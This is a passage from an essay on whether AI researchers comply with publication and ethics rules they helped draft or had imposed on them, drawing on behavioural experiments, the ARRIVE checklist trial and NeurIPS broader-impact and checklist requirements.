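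*Initial Results from the Survey of Organizational Research Climates* (Martinson, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes another survey, of about 1,000 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers at 40 leading American medical centres. More than 46% admitted to at least one of four neglectful practices in the previous three years. Five of the survey's seven measures of research climate were associated with neglect. According to *Perceptions of Research Integrity Climate in Hungarian Universities*, one of the seven covers how fairly and respectfully bodies such as ethics committees treat researchers, and how well they know the research they review. This is the measure closest to outside pressure, since an ethics committee is outside the research team, though usually inside the university.

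These associations are probably modest. In *Leaving academia*, a study of why doctoral researchers leave, people who rated their research climate worse also perceived more questionable practices around them. But the significant correlations were weak to moderate, with none above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

### What the surveys can show

People who feel unfairly treated also tend to report more misbehaviour of their own, but this correlation cannot show which came first. Unfair treatment may lead people to misbehave, but people who misbehave may also call the system unfair to excuse themselves. People frank enough to admit misconduct may also be more willing to complain. Martinson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can infer a cause from such data.

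Some other factor might also explain both the perceived unfairness and the carelessness. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Predictors of Perceived Procedural Justice*, Pignata, Winefield and colleagues (2016) surveyed 945 employees of 13 Australian universities twice to test whether factors such as work pressure, job security and autonomy predicted how fair they thought procedures were. Work pressure could easily make people careless too. If it did, fairer procedures would not make them more careful.

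The surveys also covered everyday misconduct in biomedical and social science, and dealt mostly with fairness in universities. None measured whether people would follow a rule on releasing dangerous work. They make it plausible that AI researchers would comply less with a publication rule they thought unfair, but they do not show how much less, or whether it matters that the rule came from outsiders.

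Research groups within one institution may also react quite differently to the same conference rule. Martinson and colleagues collected more than 5,200 responses from research staff at the US veterans' health service and found that research climate varied more within facilities than between them.

Compulsory review does not have to cause resentment. Stanford University set up a board to review the risks that AI projects pose to society, and researchers must complete the review before they can receive money from one of the university's major AI funding programmes. When Bernstein, Rajala and Levi (2021), in *ESR*, surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the process, 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to submit future projects. People who depend on the funding have some reason to sound cooperative. But the review comes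 early, when a project is still easy to change, and the board works with researchers to reduce the risks instead of only passing judgement. The researchers also asked for more help in reasoning about ethics, which suggests that they did not resent the requirement.

### Why researchers resent badly designed rules

The Partnership on AI considered how its own recommendations might backfire. It noted that overly bureaucratic review boards had frustrated many researchers, and it listed six faults that could make them resent a publication policy. Each fault fits at least one of the mechanisms fairly well, though the Partnership did not discuss the psychology.

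| Fault in the policy | Mechanism it could trigger | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| It costs researchers far more than it benefits society | Perceived unfairness, of the outcome more than the procedure | Spend as little time on it as possible |
| Review is too slow for the pace of AI research | Reactance, because authors lose the freedom to publish when they are ready | Post the work before the review ends |
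| Authors get no guidance or examples | Identity threat, because they feel incompetent | Write something vague or deny that there is any risk |
| Nobody explains how decisions are made | Procedural injustice | Suspect bias and disclose less |
| Authors can satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose | Crowding out, as careful authors see that effort makes no difference | Write the minimum |
| Senior leaders do not support it | Procedural injustice, if they ignore the rule themselves | Treat it as optional |

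The Partnership on AI warned that resentment could widen the rift between researchers who disagree about ethics and make them sceptical even of rules that work. A bad rule may therefore make later rules harder to introduce.

None of the six faults depends on who wrote the policy. Respected machine-learning researchers could write a rule that is slow, costly and unexplained, and their colleagues would resent it, while a government office could publish good examples and answer appeals within a week. Researchers who help with drafting may notice some of the faults earlier because they know how long experiments take and when deadlines fall, but an outside drafter could learn much of this by asking them.

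### The same rule announced in two ways

Suppose a conference introduces a disclosure rule. Researchers submitting a paper on a new generative model must add a paragraph describing the most serious likely misuse and stating whether they are withholding anything because of it. The conference will return any paper without this paragraph.

In one version, the conference announces the rule three weeks before the deadline, after newspapers run stories about fake videos. The organizers write that the field has ignored the harm it causes, that authors must now comply, and that a panel of experts will assess the paragraphs. They do not name the experts or explain their standards.

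The other version has the same duty and penalty, but the announcement comes six months ahead. It describes a case in which a similar paragraph helped other researchers prepare a defence, and says that many authors already write about misuse. It includes sample paragraphs, one of which explains honestly why the authors see no serious risk. It also names the panel and explains how to appeal.

If the main problem is reactance, the harsh announcement will make authors angrier, and some will post their full code before the deadline or send the paper elsewhere. If it is a threat to identity, authors will insist that their model is harmless, especially those whose work the newspapers criticised. If it is crowding out, authors who used to write two thoughtful pages will write only the one paragraph the panel wants. If the procedure seems unfair, authors will disclose less because they don't know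 how the panel will use what they write.

All four mechanisms predict a better response to the second announcement. A conference that tried both could therefore find that the second worked better without learning why. To find out, it would have to change one thing at a time, for example by softening the language for some authors and naming the panel for others. The second announcement might also fail, because authors might take its mild tone to mean that nobody will check.

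### Disagreement and self-interest

People who object to a rule may simply think it is wrong, and Whittlestone and Ovadya called for more work on why groups disagree about openness. Vanya Cohen's complaint about OpenAI withholding GPT-2, for example, was an argument about consequences that the company could test. An angry objection can also be correct. The researcher whose paper on explaining a language model was rejected might well be furious, and would still be right about what the paper contributed.

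AI researchers also object to some uses of AI much more than others, which blanket hostility to outsiders would not explain. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Fewer than 1% of those who opposed work on the weapons said they would do nothing about it. These answers concerned hypothetical situations, but researchers have also acted on such views. Google engineers protested against Project Maven, an American military project, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. That pressure came from inside the company, including from researchers.

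Self-interest is another possible explanation. Writing a risk statement takes time away from experiments, and companies may also have money at stake. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists contractual protection as one strategy of organisations that face protests over AI. Its example is a 1.2-billion-dollar cloud contract with the Israeli government that forbids Google and Amazon from halting services because of boycott pressure. The companies accepted that term when they signed, so it is hard to see it as a reaction to feeling threatened.

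Self-interest can also make researchers comply. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute doubted that strict rules would drive much risky work into hiding. It argued that most people able to do such work belong to universities or companies, where they need recognised publications to advance their careers, so they would gain little by releasing it some other way. This is a fair point about researchers early in their careers, but it is weaker for the large AI laboratories, which can attract attention without a conference. The Partnership on AI also noted that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review entirely.

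Experiments could distinguish these explanations because each predicts that different things will change researchers' minds. If researchers are defensive, their support for a rule should depend on the tone of the announcement, even when the rule and the reasons for it stay the same. If they disagree with the rule for good reasons, tone should matter little, but new evidence about the harm or the rule's effect on science should change their view. If they are protecting their own interests, they should object less when the conference extends the deadline or when the rule applies only to other people's papers.

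Changing who announces the rule would be a less clear test, because a researcher might reasonably trust a colleague, who is more likely than an official to know whether the rule is practical. The experimenters would have to give everyone the same information about how practical the rule was, and then see whether who announced it still made a difference.

Recording researchers' views before anyone proposes a rule would also help, because someone who had already opposed withholding models for years is probably not just reacting to the announcement. Private answers would be useful too, since researchers may publicly defend openness to please their colleagues or support a rule to please their employer.

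Trials like this are feasible even with whole organisations. In *Main outcomes of an RCT to pilot test reporting and feedback*, Martinson, Mohr and colleagues randomly assigned 41 facilities of the veterans' health service to test ways to improve research climate. A conference could run a similar trial more cheaply by randomly assigning authors to receive different announcements of the same rule, then comparing what they disclose and how they say they feel.

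## Experiments on rules people choose and rules imposed on them

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites both findings but explains why neither shows whether participating makes people comply. The farmers may have been willing to follow the rules anyway, as volunteers on a drafting committee may be.

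Kamei's *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* describes three ways that voting on a rule can affect behaviour. The first is selection, because people who would cooperate anyway are more likely to vote for the rule. The second is the signal that the result sends about what others intend to do. The third is the "democracy premium", the direct effect of having decided democratically, which is whatever effect remains after the other two. Only this premium supports the claim that people follow a rule because they had a say in it. A conference could send the signal without a vote, for example by publishing a survey showing that most authors support the rule.

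### A vote that the computer could ignore

To isolate the premium, Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 276 undergraduates at Brown University and divided them into groups of four. In each round, students played in pairs within their group, and each chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student earned 10 and the other earned 60. A student therefore always earned more by refusing, and by the tenth round only about 7% of students cooperated.

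The students then voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who didn't cooperate when the other player did. The fine cut the reward for exploiting a partner from 60 points to 48. With the fine, students could expect to earn slightly more by cooperating, but only if they were at least 94% sure that their partner would too.

After the vote, the computer selected at random whether the votes would count. If they counted, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If they didn't, the computer selected at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether there would be a fine and whether their vote had decided it, then played ten more rounds.

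In the first of these rounds, 72% of students cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it. But this comparison is misleading, because 76% of the students in the first set of groups had voted for the fine, compared with 52% in the second, and supporters of the fine might be more cooperative or better at strategy than its opponents. Since everyone had voted, even where the computer ignored the result, Dal Bó and colleagues could compare students who had voted the same way, so that differences between supporters and opponents could not explain the result.

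| Student's own vote | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group voted against the fine | Computer left the game unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% cooperated | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. After adjusting for how people voted, Dal Bó and colleagues calculated that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and 36 when the computer imposed it. The imposed fine therefore produced most of the improvement that the chosen one did.

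Supporters whose group had chosen the fine also knew that others wanted it, which might have made them more confident about cooperating. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students and gave them some information about the vote before play resumed. Among supporters who had the fine imposed on them but knew that at least two people in their group wanted it, 62.5% cooperated. This is still well below the 82% among supporters whose group had chosen the fine, so knowing that others wanted it probably explains only about a fifth of the difference.

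Opponents of the fine cooperated no more in the first round when their group had chosen it than when it was imposed. They did cooperate more in some later rounds, partly because they met supporters who were cooperating. If AI researchers behave the same way, co-drafting might mostly strengthen the commitment of people who already wanted the guideline. But in a later experiment based on this design, people who initially opposed the rule responded strongly to a democratic decision, so it is not clear who benefits most.

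Groups with tied votes offer another test, because only chance decided whether they got the fine. Over the last ten rounds, groups that got it by vote cooperated 52% of the time, compared with 44% for groups that got it from the computer. There were only 11 such groups, and the difference was not significant in most of the analyses.

### When voting makes no difference

Everyone in the 2010 experiment voted, so students with an imposed fine had also seen the computer ignore their vote. Some may have cooperated less because this annoyed them. Similarly, a conference that asks for comments and ignores them could get a worse response than one that never asked.

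Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, found a way to measure the premium without asking everyone to vote. They averaged the behavior of supporters and opponents separately in groups that chose a rule, then weighted the two averages to match the share of supporters in the whole population. They compared the result with groups that got the rule without voting. When they applied this method to the 2010 data, they found the premium again.

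They found no premium in a new experiment in which people added up sets of five two-digit numbers. Everyone started on a fixed payment. Some groups then voted on whether to keep it or switch to payment for each correct answer, while the computer chose for other groups. Voting made no difference to how many sums people got right. The researchers suggest that voting may matter only when people's best choice depends on what others do, as it did in the cooperation game but not in the arithmetic task.

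If they are right, co-drafting may help more with rules about what to withhold than with rules about what to disclose, though this is only a guess from two experiments. Withholding a model resembles the cooperation game, because one laboratory achieves little by holding back if another publishes the same thing. Writing a careful paragraph about misuse is more like doing sums, since authors can do it well whether or not anyone else does.

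The extra cooperation that comes from choosing a rule may also fade as new people join. *Inherited Institutions* describes an experiment in which one generation of players voted on a rule and a second generation inherited the result. The first generation cooperated more under a rule it had chosen than under one imposed at random, but the second generation did not cooperate more when the first had chosen the rule than when it had been imposed. But when the first generation had voted the rule down, both generations cooperated less than groups randomly assigned not to have it. New students enter AI research every year, so a guideline will soon apply mostly to people who had no part in drafting it. Regular revisions would give some of them a say.

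### A quota in Colombian villages

In the student experiments, the computer enforced the fine every time, but real authorities often make a rule and then rarely check whether people follow it. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis tested such a rule in rural Colombia in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (1999), which appeared in *World Development* in 2000.

In the summer of 1998, 112 villagers played a game in 14 groups of eight. Each player decided how many months, up to eight, to spend gathering firewood from a forest. Gathering wood earned the player money, but it also eroded the soil and lowered water quality for everyone, a problem many of the players faced at home. The group earned the most if everyone spent one month. If each player considered only their own earnings, they would each spend six months and earn about 24% as much.

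For the first 8 to 11 rounds the players could not talk, and they spent an average of about 4.4 months gathering wood. The researchers then let nine of the groups talk for three minutes between rounds, and told the other five that nobody should spend more than one month gathering wood. In each round, each player in those five groups had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, and inspected players were fined 100 points for every month over the limit.

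The quota initially reduced the players' average to 2.6 months in the first three rounds, but the average rose to 4.1 in the last three, which was not significantly different from the level before the quota. The groups that could talk averaged 3.5 months and did not return to their earlier level. A conference that introduces a rule and seldom checks it should therefore measure compliance more than once, because compliance may be higher in the first year than in later ones.

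By the end, players under the quota were gathering about as much wood as before, even though every extra month now risked a fine. Cardenas and colleagues also calculated how many months would have earned each player the most, given what the others did. Before the quota, players chose about 3.5 fewer months than this selfish amount, which suggests that they cared about the group. In the last three rounds under the quota, they chose only 1.7 fewer. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that outside regulation had crowded out concern for others.

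Across all rounds, the quota raised average earnings from 377 to 449 pesos a round, because many players obeyed it at first. But earnings fell from 403 pesos in the last three rounds before the quota to 366 in the last three under it. The fines themselves probably account for about half of that fall.

One of the five groups became more cooperative under the quota and stayed that way, while the other four made almost purely selfish choices by the end. With so few groups, one exception matters a lot. No group chose the quota for itself. The groups that did better could talk and had no quota, so the experiment cannot show whether villagers would have obeyed the same limit if they had voted for it.

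### Giving reasons instead of a say

People who help write a rule usually also hear why it is needed, and the explanation may be what makes them comply. In experiments on work goals, the psychologist Miriam Erez found that people were more committed to a goal and performed better if they had helped set it, while another psychologist, Gary Latham, found that participation made no substantial difference.

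In 1988 Latham and Erez published experiments they had designed together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. *It was science at its best*, an article from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, describes this as apparently the first published collaboration between opponents in psychology. Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies and listed everything that might explain why their results differed. Erez had worked in Israel and used discussions among five or six people, while Latham had worked in North America and usually paired one person with a supervisor or experimenter. Latham also thought his tasks had seemed more important to participants than Erez's had.

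They also discovered that their instructions had differed, which their published articles had not made clear. Latham had thanked people for taking part, told them who wanted the work done and assured them that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez had told people only what score to reach and how long they had.

After four joint experiments, Latham and Erez agreed that assigning a goal and explaining it, which they called "tell and sell", was as effective as setting one together, for both commitment and performance. Group discussion, cultural values and the importance of the task had little or no effect. Some factors, such as the difficulty of the goal, affected commitment but not performance. The two did not resolve all their differences, and each wrote a separate comment on the results.

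Erez's earlier participants may therefore have responded badly to curt instructions rather than to having no say. But Latham's instructions were also friendlier, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasons from that of tone. The thermostat study provides some evidence that reasons themselves help, since the benefit of giving one did not clearly depend on the wording.

Researchers cannot always help draft guidelines. A government may have to act quickly, and a conference with thousands of authors can include only a few on a committee. Latham and Erez's results suggest that organizers could still get much of the commitment that participation would bring by explaining which misuse worries them, why the rule would help and how authors can realistically follow it.

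Sometimes the drafters cannot publicly explain a rule. A government may have secret information about a group that wants to misuse a method, or describing exactly why a paper is dangerous could help someone exploit it. The drafters could then share their full reasons with a few trusted researchers, who could tell their colleagues whether the rule is justified.

Explaining a rule also does not correct its mistakes, such as requiring approval from an ethics board when researchers in industry may not have one. Consultation can catch such mistakes even if it does not make researchers more committed to the rule. Researchers have more chances to catch them when they help draft the rule, as in negotiated rulemaking, where an agency writes a rule with the people it will bind.

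### A required checklist for animal research

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) is a rare test of an imposed guideline on working scientists. The ARRIVE guidelines, published by an expert group in 2010, list what papers on live animals should report, such as how researchers chose the number of animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but few papers follow them closely.

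Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 submitted papers into two groups. It handled 844 as usual, encouraging authors to follow ARRIVE without requiring a checklist. For the other 845, authors had to complete a checklist giving the page where their paper dealt with each item. The journal told them that their paper could not go to review without the checklist, but it let a paper through if the authors ignored a second request. The authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

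The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the usual process and 332 from the checklist group. Trained assessors then scored each one against ARRIVE without knowing which group it came from. No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 37% of the relevant items under the usual process and 39% in the checklist group.

Only one of the 38 items clearly improved. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as their food and lighting, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors probably already had these details and could add them easily. The share that explained how the researchers chose the number of animals rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, but this could have been chance because the team compared so many items. The checklist also added about four days to the median time before a paper reached an editor.

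About 91% of authors in the checklist group completed the form, yet their papers hardly changed. This is nominal compliance, which means following the wording of a rule without fulfilling its purpose. The authors do not seem to have been defensive, since nobody questioned why the journal was asking for the checklist. But they had little reason to do more than fill it in, because PLOS ONE never compared the completed checklists with the papers.

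Checking compliance might have helped more than involving the authors in drafting. Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which reporting improved when journals checked compliance during peer review. They also cite ten Nature journals where reporting improved after editors required a different checklist at the first revision. The Nature comparison was not randomised, so something else may have caused the improvement. Hair and colleagues suggest a checklist with fewer items, since even their trained assessors often disagreed about whether a paper met some items.

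The trial compared a required checklist with ordinary encouragement. It had no group of authors who had helped write the checklist, so it cannot show whether such authors would have taken it more seriously. It does show that requiring a checklist can achieve very little, even when scientists wrote the guidelines it was based on.

### Students, villagers and biologists as stand-ins for AI researchers

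The Brown students played anonymously for about half an hour and earned an average of $24.68. Each had one of four votes, so a student's vote could easily decide the result. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings may be useful for small groups such as academic departments, but say it is unclear whether they apply to a state or nation. A research team setting its own release policy is about the size of these small groups. In a conference with thousands of authors, each would have much less influence and might feel little ownership of the rule. Also, no group in these experiments wrote its own rule, and voting for a rule that someone else designed is a weaker form of participation than drafting one.

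The Colombian villagers resemble AI researchers in some ways that the students do not. They knew one another, and the quota dealt with a problem from their own lives. Their average earnings of 7,884 pesos were also more than a day's minimum wage. But a villager who gathered less wood benefited the other players, who were sitting in the same room, while an AI researcher who withholds a dangerous model mostly protects strangers who will never know about it. Researchers may therefore start with less concern for the group, which would leave less for an outside rule to crowd out.

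The biologists are the closest match to AI researchers, because they were submitting real papers to a journal and AI conferences also rely heavily on checklists that authors fill in themselves. But ARRIVE only asks authors to report more about work they have already done. A publication guideline may ask them to leave out a result or keep a model private, which could lose them citations or a job. Authors who will fill in a form without complaint may resist such a rule, and having helped to write it could matter more to them than it would have to the biologists. It could also matter less, if what they would lose by obeying outweighs any loyalty to the rule.

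## What AI conferences' ethics requirements changed

PLOS ONE randomly assigned papers to its ARRIVE checklist or the usual process, and the comparison showed that the checklist achieved little. AI conferences have had ethics requirements since 2020, but they applied each one to all their authors at once, so the same comparison cannot be made. Researchers have had to study the effects by reading what authors wrote, surveying them, and following papers that reviewers objected to.

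### From a blog post to a rule

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It’s Time to Do Something*, complained that computing researchers advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They compared this to doctors writing about treatments without mentioning side effects. The twelve researchers, from universities and companies, had first published the text as a blog post in March 2018. They proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss all reasonable impacts of their work, good and bad, and support their claims with evidence. As a starting point, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. In many fields, reviewers could apply the proposal to the next paper they received without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

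Hecht and colleagues thought a conference should publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. They were stricter about grants, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that would hurt them. They also suggested that researchers who kept choosing harmful projects should find it hard to get jobs or promotion, as plagiarists do. They expected some authors to write boilerplate about harm and thought even that would be better than silence. They hoped that having to write about harm would give researchers a reason to build different technologies.

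In early 2020 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, the researchers who run its reviewing for a year, adopted a similar rule requiring every author to include a broader impact statement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) classes this as "governance from within", because it came from the research community rather than a government. Still, a handful of chairs made the decision, which affected more than 9,000 submissions.

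Authors had months at most to prepare. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, suggest that much of the work was already far along when the chairs announced the rule, so authors could describe their research's consequences but hardly change them. The instructions were also confusing, because the conference promised in its FAQ not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject submissions on ethical grounds. Official guidance was brief, though the conference linked to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues and to two unofficial guides. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

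Prunkl and colleagues point out that ethics boards and funders usually intervene earlier, before a project starts. But asking earlier does not guarantee better answers. They describe a British funding scheme in which nanoscience researchers had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects when they applied. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

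### The thirteen papers

NeurIPS reviewers in 2020 could also flag papers for ethical concerns. The chairs had recruited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in subjects such as AI policy and fairness, but sent them only flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers qualified, or about one submission in 700.

Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, quotes the chairs' account of the outcome. They rejected four of the papers for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. The other two presumably needed no changes. The chairs considered the process a success and praised the quality of the ethics reviews.

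The blogger was less sure, because outsiders could not see the criteria behind the four rejections. Rejecting a paper for using biased data might be legitimate, but reviewers might also reject one because they disliked its result or research question. Publishing the reasons for each rejection, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had proposed, would have partly addressed this procedural complaint.

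A conference can also publish a paper while objecting to it. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of internet censorship that used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge to test which websites they could reach. After long debates, the committee of SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, published the study with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. That may be a reasonable compromise when the harm happened during the research, but it would not help much when the danger comes from people reading the paper.

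### What authors wrote and how they felt about it

The 2020 requirement changed what papers contained. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research that found influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society. After the requirement, nearly every accepted paper included at least a few sentences on these effects.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these issues.

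About 10% of authors effectively opted out by writing that a statement did not apply to them. The figure was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of the theorists provided a statement even though the conference had told them they might not need to. Ashurst and colleagues also measured how positive the statements were by counting words, and found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They admit this is a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word.

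Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as fake news, and 6% discussed jobs. Machine-learning researchers already try to improve efficiency and robustness, so some authors were restating their technical contribution. Some statements mentioned only benefits, and some copied the conference's suggested sentence that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Others discussed benefits until the last line, which said, for example, that someone could use the method, like any other method of its kind, for military purposes.

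About 21% of the 300 statements included advice on using AI safely or effectively, such as having a person check a system's output. But when authors wrote about who should act, they often named practitioners, companies or policymakers. The statements therefore provide little evidence that authors had changed their own plans, though authors had little time to do so.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous survey, distributed through social media and research mailing lists, on how researchers approached writing broader impact statements. Fifty people answered, and about three-quarters of them had submitted to NeurIPS. The vast majority of those who wrote a statement spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% of submitters believed that the statements had no influence on decisions, and almost 90% thought it was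 unclear how reviewers would assess them.

Some respondents treated the exercise with contempt. One wrote that people who liked writing fiction would be writing novels, and another called it a burden on overworked researchers. Others felt unqualified to judge the effects of their work, while supporters valued having to think about them. Overall, 44% agreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples of good statements.

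These answers could reflect several reactions that psychologists describe. Researchers who feel unqualified may be protecting their sense of competence, and those who mock the task may resent losing control over their papers. But a theorist who calls the exercise speculative may be right. The survey was small, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer it. It shows that some authors resented the rule, but it doesn't show how common resentment was or whether it made their statements worse.

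### The 2021 checklist

NeurIPS required a separate statement for only one year. The 2021 chairs considered a survey of authors, opinions from a workshop on broader impacts, and similar efforts in other fields. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist of many questions, including whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors had to answer the question but could put the discussion anywhere in the paper.

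Authors therefore got much of what they had asked for, which shows that consultation can change a rule. The change may not have made them think harder about harm, however. The 2020 statements had not counted towards the page limit, but the new discussion did. Although the chairs added a page to compensate, authors could fill it with more results instead. Ashurst and colleagues also warned that what authors wrote would be harder to study once it no longer had its own heading.

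The conference expanded its ethics review at the same time. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers even if the papers were unlikely to be accepted. The chairs wanted the process to educate authors rather than police them. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors address an ethical problem, which they all did. It rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

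Some of these cases concerned publication directly. A few authors had demonstrated attacks on publicly used systems without properly warning the organisations responsible. Others had built models that could generate convincing fake text, faces or voices and had not thought enough about misuse. The ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion in the paper, but sometimes recommended further experiments or limits on who could obtain the code and data.

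The flags were unreliable. For 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer had raised a flag. As part of a wider experiment, two independent committees assessed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three in common. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers found no problem in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed on whether there was one in about 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because they disliked how the authors presented the results. The chairs also had to run keyword searches late in the process to find papers with well-known problems that nobody had flagged.

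### Ticking boxes in 2025

Most authors now encounter these requirements as checklists. The Association for Computational Linguistics has its own, partly modelled on the NeurIPS checklist of 2021. EMNLP, one of the leading conferences on language technology, published the completed checklists of all papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao analysed 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Of these, 1,809 came from the main conference and 1,405 from a second tier for narrower work. Each checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable.

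Authors usually answered yes when asked about reproducibility, such as whether they had described their experiments, but much less often when asked whether they had discussed potential risks of their work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% dismissed the risks. They count only 223 "no" answers to this question in the main conference, so most of the others who dismissed the risks probably marked it as not applicable, which requires no explanation. Some of them may have been right, since a study of grammar in an old text may carry no serious risk, but the answers alone do not distinguish them from authors who never considered the question.

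Authors who answer no are supposed to explain why. Across all the questions in the main conference, 44.9% of these explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. About one in six authors who answered that they had not discussed risks left the explanation blank. Length is a rough guide to quality, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, because ten words are sometimes enough. Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of main-conference papers, authors answered no to a general question and yes to a more specific one that depended on it. For example, some said they had not used or created any data, code or models, then said they had documented them.

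The authors knew their answers would be public, and all of these papers had passed peer review, yet some authors still filled in the form carelessly. This resembles the nominal compliance in the ARRIVE trial. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form reject blank explanations and contradictory answers, and that reviewers look more closely at papers whose authors discuss no risks. The first check could be automated, but only a reader can judge whether a discussion of risk is any good.

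### Which came first, openness or checklists?

Checklists might still have long-term effects that a single year's answers would not show. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in a decade of papers. They studied reproducibility checklists, which cover matters such as code and data but not necessarily harm to society. NeurIPS introduced its first one in 2019, before the broader impact statement.

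The team used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each paper that reported experiments, they recorded whether it provided open code, open data, the split between training and test data, an outline of the algorithm, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64% over the decade.

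To test whether checklists had caused such gains, Coakley and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the yearly percentages for each item at each conference, one for the years before the checklist and one for the years after. If a checklist helped, the second line should be steeper. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by an average of 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 after it, so the checklist made no obvious difference. The share describing the hardware rose by 0.81 points a year before and 11.74 after.

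Seven items at five conferences make 35 comparisons. If checklists had no effect, the slope should increase by chance in about half of them, or 17 or 18. It increased in 15. Chance alone would produce at least 15 increases 84% of the time, so the comparisons show no sign that checklists generally sped up improvement.

| Conference | What it introduced | Items whose slope increased |
|---|---|---|
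| NeurIPS | Checklist in 2019 | 5 of 7 |
| AAAI | Checklist in 2021 | 1 of 7 |
| IJCAI | Checklist in 2021 | 4 of 7 |
| ICLR | Optional statement in 2022 | 3 of 7 |
| ICML | Checklist in 2023 | 2 of 7 |

Most of the gains were under way before any conference had a checklist, so checklists cannot have started them. But the comparison is a weak test of whether checklists helped later. By 2024, 91% of papers used open data, which left little room for further increases. The results for ICML after its checklist cover only two years, too few to show a trend. The NeurIPS checklist may also have influenced papers at other conferences before those conferences adopted their own, since many researchers submit to several. The share of papers describing the hardware rose faster after the change at all five conferences, which suggests that a checklist can work when the missing information is easy to add.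 Similarly, the ARRIVE checklist clearly improved only the reporting of details that authors probably already had.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that the checklists and the gains may both have come from a broader movement towards open science. If so, the conferences wrote down a publication norm that was already spreading. A guideline on dangerous research would not have that advantage, because it might ask authors to withhold code when their colleagues increasingly expect them to share it.

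### Whether the research changed

The chairs of NeurIPS's 2022 ethics review wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) that the conference introduced the review to raise awareness and thereby improve how people conduct research. Longer discussions of harm would not be enough to meet that aim. To test whether anything more had happened, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers after reviewers flagged them, in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*.

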